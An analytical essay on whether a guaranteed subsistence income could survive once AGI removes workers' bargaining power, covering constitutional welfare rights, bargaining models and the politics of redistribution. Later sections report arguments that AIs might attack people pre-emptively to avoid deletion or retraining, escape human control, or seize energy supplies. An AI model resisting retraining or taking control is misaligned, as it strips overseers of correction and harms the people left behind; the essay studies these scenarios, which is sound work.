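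Under the ruling, Congress still can't cut people off on a basis that is "patently arbitrary" and has no rational justification, but almost any cut made to save money would pass that test. In a later case, California argued that a change to the law had taken its property by altering its agreement with the program. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 87-10* recounts that the Supreme Court rejected this argument too, because the reserved power had put the state on notice.

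American law protects a public benefit well against the recipient's creditors but poorly against Congress. It protects privately owned shares better against Congress, which must pay fair compensation if it takes them, but the owner can sell them or lose them to creditors. Anyone designing a subsistence floor therefore has to choose which risks to accept. Alaska Native shares combine the advantages, since shareholders own them but can't sell them. A government can still tax the dividends heavily without taking the shares.

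### A constitutional right to a minimum

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not explicitly grant a right to welfare benefits, but in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to a minimum existence from Article 1, on human dignity, and Article 20, which makes Germany a "social" state. The right covers food, clothing, housing, heating and health, as well as some participation in social, cultural and political life. The Basic Law forbids amendments that would abandon the principles of those two articles, so no majority can lawfully abolish the right.

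The court left the amount to parliament but checked how parliament had arrived at it. It found, for example, that lawmakers had set young children's benefits at 60% of the adult rate without working out what children need. It gave them until the end of the year to calculate the benefits properly. After the recalculation, the rate for a single adult rose by only €5 a month, from €359 to €364.

In November 2019, the court ruled on benefit cuts in the case of a man who had turned down a warehouse job. It allowed the job center to cut the standard payment by 30% for people who don't cooperate, as long as officials can make exceptions for hardship and restore the money when the person complies. It rejected cuts of 60% and complete withdrawal under the rules then in force. But it left room for full withdrawal when someone refuses, without good reason, an actual job that would support them. That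 exception would matter less if machines pushed all wages below subsistence, because nobody would have such a job to refuse.

German politicians have since tested the limits the judges set. A 2024 law allows job centers to withhold the standard payment, though not the rent, for up to two months from people who persistently refuse work. In December 2025 the cabinet approved a stricter bill, due to take effect in July 2026, under which people who repeatedly miss appointments can eventually lose all their benefits, including rent. The right to a minimum existence has not prevented such attempts, but any government that makes one has to consider that the court might strike it down.

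South Africa's constitution contains explicit rights to housing, food, water and social security, which the state must fulfil gradually, "within its available resources". Irene Grootboom was one of about 900 people, more than half of them children, living on a sports field near Cape Town after bulldozers destroyed their shacks in an eviction. In 2000 the Constitutional Court ruled in their case that the government's housing program was unreasonable because it made no provision for people with no shelter.

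The court did not order the state to give Grootboom a house, and it declined to define a minimum that everyone could claim immediately. The government later set up an emergency housing program, but Grootboom died in 2008, still living in a shack. If judges treated food the same way, a person in Marta's position could demand a reasonable state plan for feeding people like her, but not food for herself.

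### Do such rights raise social spending?

By 2012, 81% of the world's constitutions included a right to education, 71% protected access to health care, 63% included a right to social security and 39% a right to housing. Chilton and Versteeg (2017), in *Rights without Resources*, tested whether governments that adopt such rights spend more on them.

A draft of the study used data from about 180 countries between 1970 and 2012. Chilton and Versteeg matched countries that had adopted a right to education or health care with similar countries that had not. They also ran fixed-effects regressions, which follow each country over time so that lasting differences between countries do not distort the result. In their main tests, neither right led to a statistically significant increase in spending, and they found little sign of an effect big enough to matter. School enrollment and life expectancy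 did not improve either. Some additional tests, which included rights to housing and social security, gave a few positive results, but the overall pattern was the same.

Other studies have mostly found the same, except on health. Rosevear's *Realizing Social Rights* (2017) examined 195 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found moderately strong evidence that a right to health raises public health spending. The right to social security, which is closest to a subsistence guarantee, was not correlated with income inequality.

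One explanation is that courts cannot enforce many of these rights. openDemocracy's *Legalizing economic and social rights won’t help poor* describes a survey of 188 constitutions by the Danish economist Christian Bjørnskov and a colleague. Of these, 75 included social and economic rights, but only 37 let judges enforce them. Enforcement by judges may not be enough, since *Constitutional law meets comparative politics* finds no correlation between court protection of welfare rights and the welfare that countries provide.

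The remedies judges order may explain part of this. According to research that Chilton and Versteeg review, most courts help the individual who sues and rarely order reforms for everyone. In Colombia and Brazil, this has often favored people who could afford to go to court over the very poor. Some courts have also ordered governments not to cut existing spending, which is easier for a judge than designing a new program.

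Such orders matter most for a floor that already exists. Chilton and Versteeg asked whether a new right raises spending, whereas Marta needs to know whether an old one would stop a cut. Their results bear on this only indirectly. If rights regularly prevented large cuts, countries with them should gradually have come to spend more than similar countries without them, and on average they did not. But an average over 180 countries, many with weak courts, could easily come out this way even if the right works in a few of them. Germany may well be one of those few, although its right came from judges rather than from a constitutional article on benefits.

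### Who enforces each protection

| Protection | What it guards against | What can still go wrong | Who has to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling or pledging | A bad bargain by the holder | Seizure by creditors, cuts by the government | Judges who refuse to uphold the sale |
| Spendthrift trust | Sale and most creditors | A careless or dishonest trustee | The trustee, and judges who supervise the trustee |
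| Individually owned shares | Seizure without compensation | Sale, heavy taxes, no dividends | Judges, and a treasury that pays what they order |
| Fund principal protected by the constitution | Politicians who want to spend the capital | Cuts to the yearly payment | Fund managers, judges, and voters asked to approve an amendment |
| Benefit under an ordinary statute | Arbitrary exclusion and, in Social Security's case, most creditors | Cuts or repeal | Legislators, and the voters who elect them |
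| Constitutional right to a minimum | Repeal by an ordinary majority | A minimum set too low, long delays, defiance | A constitutional court, and a government that obeys it |

A floor could combine several of these protections in an inalienable share in a fund, with both the principal and the payout formula written into the constitution. Such a share would have withstood Marta's hospital bill and Governor Walker's veto. But each added protection also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the payout rose with general inflation while food prices rose faster, it could eventually buy Marta too little food, and raising it would require a constitutional amendment.

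No combination of legal protections removes the need for someone to carry them out. Marta can refuse to sell, and she can file a lawsuit, but she can't make a treasury send the money. Courts don't command an army or control the budget, and Chilton and Versteeg name Hungary, Poland, Romania and Turkey as countries where judges who stood in a government's way have risked losing their powers. Law can make taking away Marta's floor slower, more public and more embarrassing, but that protects her only as long as enough officials, judges and voters are willing to keep upholding it.

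## Why would the powerful keep paying for people they do not need?

The officials, judges and voters who uphold a subsistence guarantee today have practical reasons to care about ordinary people. Governments rely largely on taxes from work, companies need staff, and armies need soldiers. If machines replaced people in all these roles, those who decide whether Marta eats might no longer need anything from her.

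### What a worker can bargain for

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two people will divide the gain from a deal. Each has a *disagreement payoff*, which is what they get if bargaining fails. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two people's gains over their disagreement payoffs. If each person values every extra dollar as much as the last, they split the gain equally.

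Suppose an owner can produce 10 units alone, a worker can produce nothing alone, and together they can produce 11. If the worker gets *w* of the extra unit, the owner gains 1 − *w*. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, *w*(1 − *w*), so the worker gets 0.5. But she needs 2 units to live. If a unit is worth $5,000, Marta needs $10,000 and gets $2,500. Her need doesn't affect her share, and desperation would reduce it, because Nash's solution gives less to the side that is more afraid of losing the deal.

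If the worker adds *v* instead of 1, she gets *v*/2, which falls to zero along with *v*. She can do better if she has an income of *d* whether or not they agree, or if she can do the owner *c* units of harm by refusing. If carrying out that threat would cost her *k*, her total income is

*d* + (*v* + *c* − *k*)/2.

| The worker's position | *d* | *v* | *c* | *k* | Her income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
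| She has a job and owns nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| She has a job and a stake | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A machine replaces her, and she keeps the stake | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| She has no job or stake, but can do damage safely | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| She can do the same damage, but would suffer as much herself | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The stake helps her only if the owner can't take it away when bargaining fails. Threats are a poor substitute. To get the income she needs, she must be able to do damage worth twice that amount, and prison or injury would cancel the advantage.

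Banding together doesn't help people if none of them has anything to contribute, which is why the starving villagers in Coles and Hammond's model could not block the market outcome. The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on rational cooperation for mutual advantage. Stiefenhofer (2025) argues in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* that AGI disrupts this principle because labor would no longer be a reason to cooperate.

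### When refusing costs more than paying

Bargaining over work is only one reason to pay someone. Let *F* be the yearly cost of a floor, *C* the cost to the payer of refusing it, and *V* the most the payer would give up to keep the recipients alive. Paying costs *F*. Refusing costs *C* and also loses something the payer values at *V*. A payer who weighs the two will therefore pay only if

*C* + *V* ≥ *F*.

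When Marta has no wage, *F* is $10,000. A court, an election or a threat of revolt can each raise *C* by roughly the chance of a bad outcome for the payer multiplied by the loss. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly each safeguard can weaken.

| Safeguard | How refusing could hurt the payer | Cost of refusing | If the safeguard weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | An 80% chance of having to pay the $10,000 and a $4,000 penalty | $11,200 | $1,120, if the government obeys one ruling in ten |
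| Election | A 30-point lower chance of keeping an office worth $40,000 per recipient | $12,000 | $2,000, if the chance falls by only 5 points |
| Revolt | A 2% chance of losing $600,000 per recipient | $12,000 | $600, if the chance is 0.1% |

At full strength, any one of the three makes paying worthwhile. In the last column, the three together come to $3,720, so the payer must value Marta's life at at least $6,280 a year. That may not be much to ask of a very rich person. But rich people, like the village's landowners, may each leave the giving to the others, so *V* matters most when they decide together, as taxpayers do.

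### If the strong simply take

The test assumes that the payer owns the money. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society without property rights, in which people have a known ranking of strength and can take anything from anyone weaker. A *jungle equilibrium* is a division of goods in which nobody wants anything they could take from a weaker person or pick up unclaimed. One way to find such a division is to let the strongest person choose first, then the second strongest, and so on.

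Suppose five people share 10 units of food, and each needs 2 units to survive and can eat at most 4. The two strongest eat 4 each, the third eats 2, and the other two starve. This outcome is Pareto efficient, like the one in the village. If the harvest doubles to 20 and the strong are no more generous than before, all five eat 4 units.

The weakest eat in this example only because the strong get full. Piccione and Rubinstein defend this assumption by pointing out that people can physically consume only so much. But they agree that the desire for wealth probably has no such limit, since people also want it for influence and status. An owner who can turn crops into robot fuel will always want more crops. If the strongest person wants all 20 units for fuel, the other four starve, and a larger harvest would not help them because he would want that too.

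Piccione and Rubinstein also show that a market can closely resemble the jungle. In one example, a chief who wants only gold sells houses to merchants, and the merchant with the most gold gets his favorite house. If the merchants instead differ in strength and take the houses, strongest first, each ends up with the same house. A person with neither gold nor strength fares the same under either system.

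The basic model leaves out the losses from fighting and the ability of weak people to band together, as they do in an election or a revolt. Power can also take gentler forms, such as the rank, seniority, charm and rhetoric that Richter and Rubinstein (2024) mention in a chapter also called *Equilibrium in the Jungle*. People who can't work can still have power through persuasion, unless machines become better at that too.

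Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, does make fighting costly. With no authority above them, the contestants in his model divide their effort between producing things and fighting over them. He finds that this can last only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and if incomes stay above the minimum for survival. A common formula for such contests is

*s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> = (*e*<sub>1</sub>/*e*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*m*</sup>,

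where *s* is each side's share of the goods, *e* is its fighting effort, and *m* measures how decisive an advantage in fighting is. Suppose two groups fight over 6 units, each needs 2, and one fights twice as hard as the other.

| Decisiveness, *m* | Weaker group's share | Weaker group's income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.7 |

When fighting is not very decisive, the weaker group survives without anyone's generosity. Autonomous weapons could hurt that group both by giving their owners a bigger advantage and by making any advantage more decisive.

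Hirshleifer's conditions may be too strict, though. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) accounts for how hard it is to get group members to act together. He finds that fighting and production can then coexist even when fighting is very decisive and people need high incomes, although the balance becomes easier to upset. The contestants in both models produce as well as fight, and people whose work has no market value would bring even less to the contest than they do.

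### Why elites gave poor people the vote

Rich elites have often promised help when they feared a revolt, but they may break such a promise once the threat has passed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this is why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote instead of only giving them money. With the vote, these men could keep demanding transfers after the danger of revolt had passed.

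Suppose that poor families with the vote would get $1,000 a year each in transfers. A revolt would get them only $600 a year, because the fighting would destroy much of the wealth. If families count each year's money as worth 10% less than the previous year's, a permanent $600 a year is worth $6,000 to them and a permanent $1,000 a year is worth $10,000. The elite could instead pay $1,000 now and promise to continue, but everyone knows it will pay only in years when a revolt threatens. If the chance of that is *q* each year, the promise is worth

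$1,000 × (1 + 9*q*).

If the threat of revolt arises one year in ten, the promise is worth $1,900. The families would rather revolt, so the elite gives them the vote. If the threat arises six years in ten, the promise is worth $6,400, and payments alone are enough to prevent a revolt. Poor people who are always ready to revolt are therefore less likely to get the vote, because the elite's promises to them are believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy, whereas Britain and France extended the vote.

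The British prime minister Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831, after years of riots, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The 1832 act still left 23 million people without a vote. Parliament extended the vote again in 1867, after riots in Hyde Park, and in 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and between 1906 and 1914 the government introduced public pensions and health and unemployment insurance. Sweden began large-scale redistribution only after it became democratic around 1918. This history supports Acemoglu and Robinson's case in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018) more securely than their model's exact thresholds do.

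AGI could weaken this mechanism in two ways. If machines can put down any revolt, the families in the example can't credibly threaten to revolt, and the elite doesn't have to offer them even the temporary $1,000. The elite might also take back votes it had already given. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that this can't happen, arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. But it has happened, and they note in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that many military coups in Latin America specifically aimed to reduce redistribution.

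Fear doesn't explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changing values. Suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they posed no serious threat of revolution. Giving women the vote also shifted little money from rich to poor, so the rich had less reason to resist it. In terms of the test, *V* can be enough when *F* is small.

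### Two countries with the same oil money

One common argument compares AGI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue has little financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, because it doesn't need to tax their work. The same would be true of a government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies. Most rich countries are still far from that point. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil.

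Oil states have varied widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s. Each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

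Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, and he built clinics and schools while fighting the rebels. He kept spending for decades after the rebellion ended in 1976, which suggests that this kind of support can outlast the threat that produced it, although the threat never entirely disappeared. After protests in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment to people looking for work.

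Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and Norwegians as a whole have benefited from the money without a rebellion or a generous autocrat. A study by the economists Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. This is the most encouraging evidence from oil states, and it suggests that how good a government is before AGI arrives matters a great deal.

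But all of these governments still needed people. They employed engineers, officials and police, and Oman's sultan needed soldiers who would not join the rebels. A state with machines for all of those jobs would depend on its people far less than any oil state has.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over governments without a coup or a rebellion by AI. They describe three ways in which states now depend on citizens:

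- Governments need a productive population to tax.
- Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and they have families among the people they would have to suppress.
- Officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply the law.

Each of these gives ordinary people some protection even where elections are unfair, and AI could weaken all three. A government would have reason to let this happen, because rivals that relied on machines would be richer and better armed.

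A public floor could make the problem worse. Citizens have some power over a government that depends on their taxes, but once they depend on it for their income, it can threaten to cut them off. If Marta joined a protest, an official could put her $10,000 "under review", and she would run out of food before any court heard her case. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because relying on the state to fix the economy leaves people more exposed if the state stops serving them.

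They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their say in how the economy develops, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment breaks a subsistence guarantee, but relative disempowerment could lead to it, because people with no say could not stop a later cut to the guarantee.

The argument works better as a list of protections that people could lose than as a forecast, because Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely these losses are or how fast they would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument also depends on what officials choose to automate. A country could have robots pack every box and still employ human judges and soldiers, though this might be less efficient.

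Elections would remain, too, and if most people lost their jobs, those who relied on the floor would be a majority of voters. They would only need to agree on keeping it. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that democracy doesn't reliably make incomes more equal, but a floor requires much less than equality. As long as the army and the tax office obey an elected government, a majority that needs the floor to eat would be hard to ignore. The danger is that a few people who control the machines might no longer have to obey that government.

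### Would owners need customers?

Some people expect owners to support everyone else out of self-interest, because companies need customers. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, Stiefenhofer (2025) warns that firms could produce more and more while fewer people can afford to buy anything, and proposes a universal basic income partly to keep up demand.

Keeping customers is a weak reason for owners to pay people. Suppose an owner gives Marta $10,000 and she spends all of it on his groceries. He gets his money back but has given away the groceries. He would have been better off keeping them, or using the same land and robots to make something he wanted. Owners can also sell to one another and consume everything they produce, as the landowners in the village did with their harvest.

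Demand could give companies a reason to support payments for a while during the transition. A company that has built supermarkets for millions of customers would lose a lot if those customers all ran out of money at once, and payments could keep its stores busy. But every company would prefer its competitors to fund the payments, and over time it could close its stores and build something else.

### How cheap the floor could become

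World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. The table shows the cost of paying all eight billion people the same amount, assuming prices and population do not change.

| Yearly payment per person | Total | Share of output today | After tenfold growth | After hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,095, the World Bank's line | $8.8 trillion | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| $10,000, Marta's need | $80 trillion | 67% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
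| $15,960, the US guideline | $128 trillion | 106% | 10.6% | 1.1% |

Today's 7.3% is probably too high, because the World Bank's line is in international dollars and most goods cost less in poor countries. Paying only people who fall short would also be much cheaper than paying everyone. After tenfold growth, giving everyone on Earth $10,000 would take a smaller share of output than the roughly 8% rich countries now spend on public pensions. If land and energy became ten times as expensive, Marta would need $16,700, and giving everyone that much would take about 11% of output.

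A floor that costs 1% of output is much easier to sustain than one that costs 67%, because *C* and *V* can be much smaller. But people don't always pay for something just because it is cheap. Ending extreme poverty would take $888 billion a year, and nobody has paid it, even though it is only 0.7% of world output.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of what people will pay for strangers who can't vote or strike. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.3% of their national income. If the owners of an automated economy gave the same share of world output, that output would have to grow about 24-fold to cover $1,095 for everyone, and more than 220-fold to cover $10,000. At the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, that would take about 19 and 33 years. Giving at this rate could eventually support everyone, but far too late for people whose wages had already collapsed. People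 are usually more generous to their fellow citizens than to foreigners, so a national floor might come sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues also object that those who resist the pressure to replace people with machines will lose out to those who don't. Owners who support people could lose out in the same way, depending on how the floor grows. Suppose two owners each have $100 billion invested at 20% a year, and one of them pays $1 billion a year to support people. The payment stays the same while both fortunes grow, so that owner never falls more than 5% behind. If the payment is instead 1% of the owner's wealth every year, the gap keeps growing and reaches about a third after 50 years. A floor that covers only subsistence is much less vulnerable to competition than one that rises with the economy, as long as growth continues and subsistence doesn't become more expensive.

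### Who gets support without working today

Pensioners, children and many disabled people already live on what others produce, and rich societies have supported them for generations. This is the best evidence that people don't have to be useful in order to eat. But most of them have some bargaining power, either their own or through others.

Pensioners worked in the past, and current workers want to keep the system going because they expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners also vote. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Children have parents who can vote for them to be supported, and governments have long treated schools as an investment in future workers and soldiers.

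Disabled people who have never worked are a better test. In the United States, Supplemental Security Income pays disabled and elderly people with very little money up to $994 a month in 2026, or $11,928 a year, even if they have never had a job. That is enough to cover Marta's $10,000, so a country can provide a floor for people with no work record. The average retired worker gets about twice as much from Social Security, under less strict rules. A single person with more than $2,000 in savings generally gets nothing from Supplemental Security Income, and Congress has not raised that limit since 1989, although prices have more than doubled. The payment has kept up with prices because the law adjusts it automatically.

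Even these recipients may benefit from other people's power. They have relatives who vote, and voters who work could become disabled themselves. Relatives had some influence even under the Nazi government, which gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes between January 1940 and August 1941, after years of propaganda about what such people cost everyone else. Protests by relatives and clergy helped to stop the gassing, but staff went on killing patients by other means until the end of the war.

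No country has ever supported a population it didn't need, so nobody can say how much of today's support comes from kindness alone. Payments to people who have never worked suggest that some of it does. Groups with more bargaining power seem to get more. Retired workers get the most, citizens who have never worked get less, and poor people abroad get very little. If that pattern held after AGI, Marta's prospects would depend heavily on whether the people who controlled the machines still saw her as a fellow citizen.

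## Which arrangements could last without human bargaining power?

Suppose the machines' owners could cut off Marta's $10,000 without facing a strike, a lost election or a court order that anyone would enforce. They would keep paying only if refusing would harm them in some other way, or if they valued her life enough. People could try to protect themselves now, while they still have leverage. They could own the things that keep them alive, or rely on property laws that the powerful also need. Developers could build machines that care about people or obey laws protecting them, and many separate institutions could each promise to pay.

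### Using leverage while it lasts

Workers can still strike and voters can still change governments, so they could win concessions today that would be out of reach later. If AI companies promised to pay everyone $10,000 a year from 2040, the promise would cost them almost nothing until then, when perhaps nobody could force them to keep it. If they handed over shares now instead, their present shareholders would bear the cost at once. The shares would still depend on courts and company managers to honor them, but a later government that wanted them back would have to seize them.

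Anthropic offers recent examples of a promise that was easy to revoke and a transfer that is harder to undo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reviews a critic's complaints about the company, including that it abandoned its commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Anthropic could drop the commitment by rewriting its own policy, but it can't recover the stock that way.

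People who take power later may have reasons to break even a carefully drafted commitment, since they did not make it themselves and a rival may be spending on chips or weapons what they spend on subsistence. Better drafting also can't protect a commitment from someone powerful enough to escape the courts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine that people and AIs sign a contract not to attack each other and that the AIs break it by taking over, leaving no court to hear the case. A dictator who seized a country with an army of robots would escape judgment in the same way.

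Humans may do better to use their bargaining power to keep that power than to exchange it for promises. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, wants humanity to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. He sees little economic reason to build such AIs rather than ones that follow human instructions. But every later government would have to maintain the ban, and Millidge expects some AIs to escape human control in the long run anyway.

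### Owning the means of staying alive

The magazine Logic points out that peasants before capitalism could trade, but they grew their own food and did not depend on the market for necessities. Marta might live in a similar way with half an acre of cropland, a robot to work it and some solar panels. By the earlier round figures for crops and sunlight, a robot that draws one kilowatt and a house that uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year need less than 2,000 square feet of panels. Someone has to pay for the land and equipment at the start. After that, she could still eat if her wage fell to zero and the price of bread rose tenfold.

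The arrangement also makes it harder for a government to starve Marta. It could end a dividend by not paying it, but to end her harvest it would have to send someone to take the land or the robot, which takes more effort and is more visible.

Evicting her may not cost enough to deter a company that wants her land, though. If a solar company could earn $10,500 a year from her half acre, and its machines could evict her for $5,000, it would recover the expense in about six months. Growing her own food lets her eat without having anything to sell, but it does not stop a stronger party from taking her land. If everyone had half an acre, their plots would cover about as much land as the world now uses for crops, so machines that needed more land would eventually have a reason to take some of theirs.

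Marta could also lose her independence without being evicted. Many owners of Native American allotments lost their farms because they could not pay property tax, and a household that sells nothing has no cash for taxes. A manufacturer could disable her robot through a software update. If the robot costs $50,000 and lasts ten years, she would also need $5,000 a year to replace it, which is half her entire reservation need today. A town of several thousand people could share a workshop and a clinic, but it could hardly make its own chips or most of its medicines. Stocks of spare parts and drugs would give it some years to respond if suppliers cut it off.

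### A property law that the powerful also need

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what robots want and more about whether they obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they want low prices and neighbors who won't rob them, and don't much care about the neighbors' other values. Hanson expects people to prosper for a long time if the law that keeps peace among robots also keeps peace between robots and people. People would live on what they own, and the robots would enforce the law because they needed it too.

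A response on the forum LessWrong, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, begins with the obvious objection. Someone strong enough to take a person's property would seem to gain by doing so if

*V* − *S* > *H*,

where *V* is the value of the property, *S* is the cost of stealing it, and *H* is the value of anything the person might produce with it. AGI could make *H* very small by comparison, so the person's safety would depend on *S*. The response's author nevertheless became somewhat more hopeful about law after thinking it through.

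Hanson's argument works if theft from ordinary people makes everyone's property less secure, because *S* is then large. Suppose that ordinary people own $1 trillion of assets and the machine owners $100 trillion, and that assets earn 10% a year. Seizing the $1 trillion would bring the machine owners another $100 billion a year. But if each of them then feared being next and spent an extra 0.1% of their wealth every year on guarding it, this would cost them $100 billion a year and cancel the gain.

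Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of the merchants it prosecuted. Foreigners could not collect debts from a merchant in prison, so they became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. The seizures damaged commerce, as Hanson's argument predicts, but the Inquisition continued them because it kept the assets and the lost trade hurt others. By contrast, the United States took tens of millions of acres of reservation land while settlers' property remained secure. Settlers presumably did not feel threatened by a rule that applied only to Native Americans.

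Machines and their owners could exclude ordinary people in a similar way. This would be harder if ordinary people held their savings in the same funds, and under the same contracts, as the machines and owners did. Even then, property law protects only what someone already owns. Marta gets nothing from it until someone gives her a stake, and owners could use the same law to resist the taxes that would pay for one.

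### Would AIs trade with people instead of attacking them?

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs with their own goals might want to share a legal system with people. Under current law, a company may delete or retrain an AI it owns, so a capable AI with different goals would have a reason to strike first. They model the conflict with made-up payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

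Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and either side could enforce the deal in court. In their example, each side gains 3 units of value from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so both are better off keeping the peace.

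Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally only increase the number of trades required. This is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade, which is about 20% a year with one trade a day but only 0.7% a year with one a month. If each trade counts for a fraction *r* less than the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/*r*. At *r* = 0.1% that is 3,000, so no number of trades makes up for the 5,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more, each side should still attack if it expects the other to.

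The proposal also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labor becomes worthless, these rights will make nobody safer once the AIs have bought the resources they want. Like Smith, they think labor could remain valuable for a long time if AIs are short of chips rather than energy. But if energy is the limit, AIs would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

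Even people with nothing to sell could be protected if fighting them would destroy enough resources. If an AI were certain to win a war but expected it to destroy 2% of the world's resources, it would do better to leave people up to 2% than to fight. If the economy grew a hundredfold, giving everyone $10,000 would take 0.7% of output. This reasoning fails if the AI can win with almost no losses, and Salib and Goldstein agree that a sufficiently powerful AI could.

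### What happened to the landowners

Millidge doubts that owning capital would keep people in control even if everyone respected their property. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. In many countries this happened peacefully. The fastest growth was in factories, railways and other new businesses, which landowners did not understand well and often did not invest in. People who spread their savings across today's stock market could miss the AI economy's new sectors in the same way.

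He adds that incumbents can't capture every gain, so newcomers (here, AIs with money of their own) gradually accumulate a larger share. The decline in people's share matters more for control than for subsistence. If their share of the world's wealth fell by 30% every time the economy doubled, then after ten doublings they would own less than 3% of that wealth but be 29 times as rich as before. Millidge thinks that almost everyone might live in great abundance while their share shrinks toward zero. People whose small holdings earn less than the average would do worse, and land and energy could become expensive enough to cancel the gain.

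His point about managers is more worrying for anyone who lives on dividends. Investors already know much less about a company than the people who run it, and the gap would widen if AIs ran it faster than any shareholder could follow. Without breaking the law, the managers could keep reinvesting the profits and pay Marta nothing, even though she still owned her shares.

### Machines that care about people

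The United States has six to seven million horses by industry estimates, about twice as many as its farms had in 1960, and most of them do no farm work. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that these horses survive mainly because people like them. They expect that even fewer would be left if someone sold artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate. They argue that people could not stay useful to a superintelligent AI, because it could always find a better use for the same matter and energy. Human survival would then depend on the AI caring about people, which they consider unlikely if companies race to build it.

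In a very rich economy, guaranteed subsistence would take only a tiny share of output, so machines that cared even slightly about people might provide it. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the machines would care slightly or not at all. Owners who love horses still decide which ones to breed, sell or put down, so the machines would also have to care about what people actually need.

Developers do try to train AI systems to care about people. Anthropic lists this as a goal in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. If that training worked, AI systems would restore one of the protections that Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove.

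### Machines that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues have proposed that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when these would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, explains that it relies on an old principle of agency law, under which an employee who acts for an employer must still obey the law. Suppose a minister, without legal authority, orders the treasury's computers to stop paying people who joined a protest. A law-following system would keep sending Marta her money. Taxpayers or machine owners would still fund the floor, but the payment would no longer depend on an official brave enough to refuse the order.

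The same system would stop her payments as soon as the legislature repealed them. Governor Walker's cut to the Alaska dividend was legal, so a law-following treasury would have carried it out. Such machines can therefore defend the floor only if it is already in law and protected against repeal.

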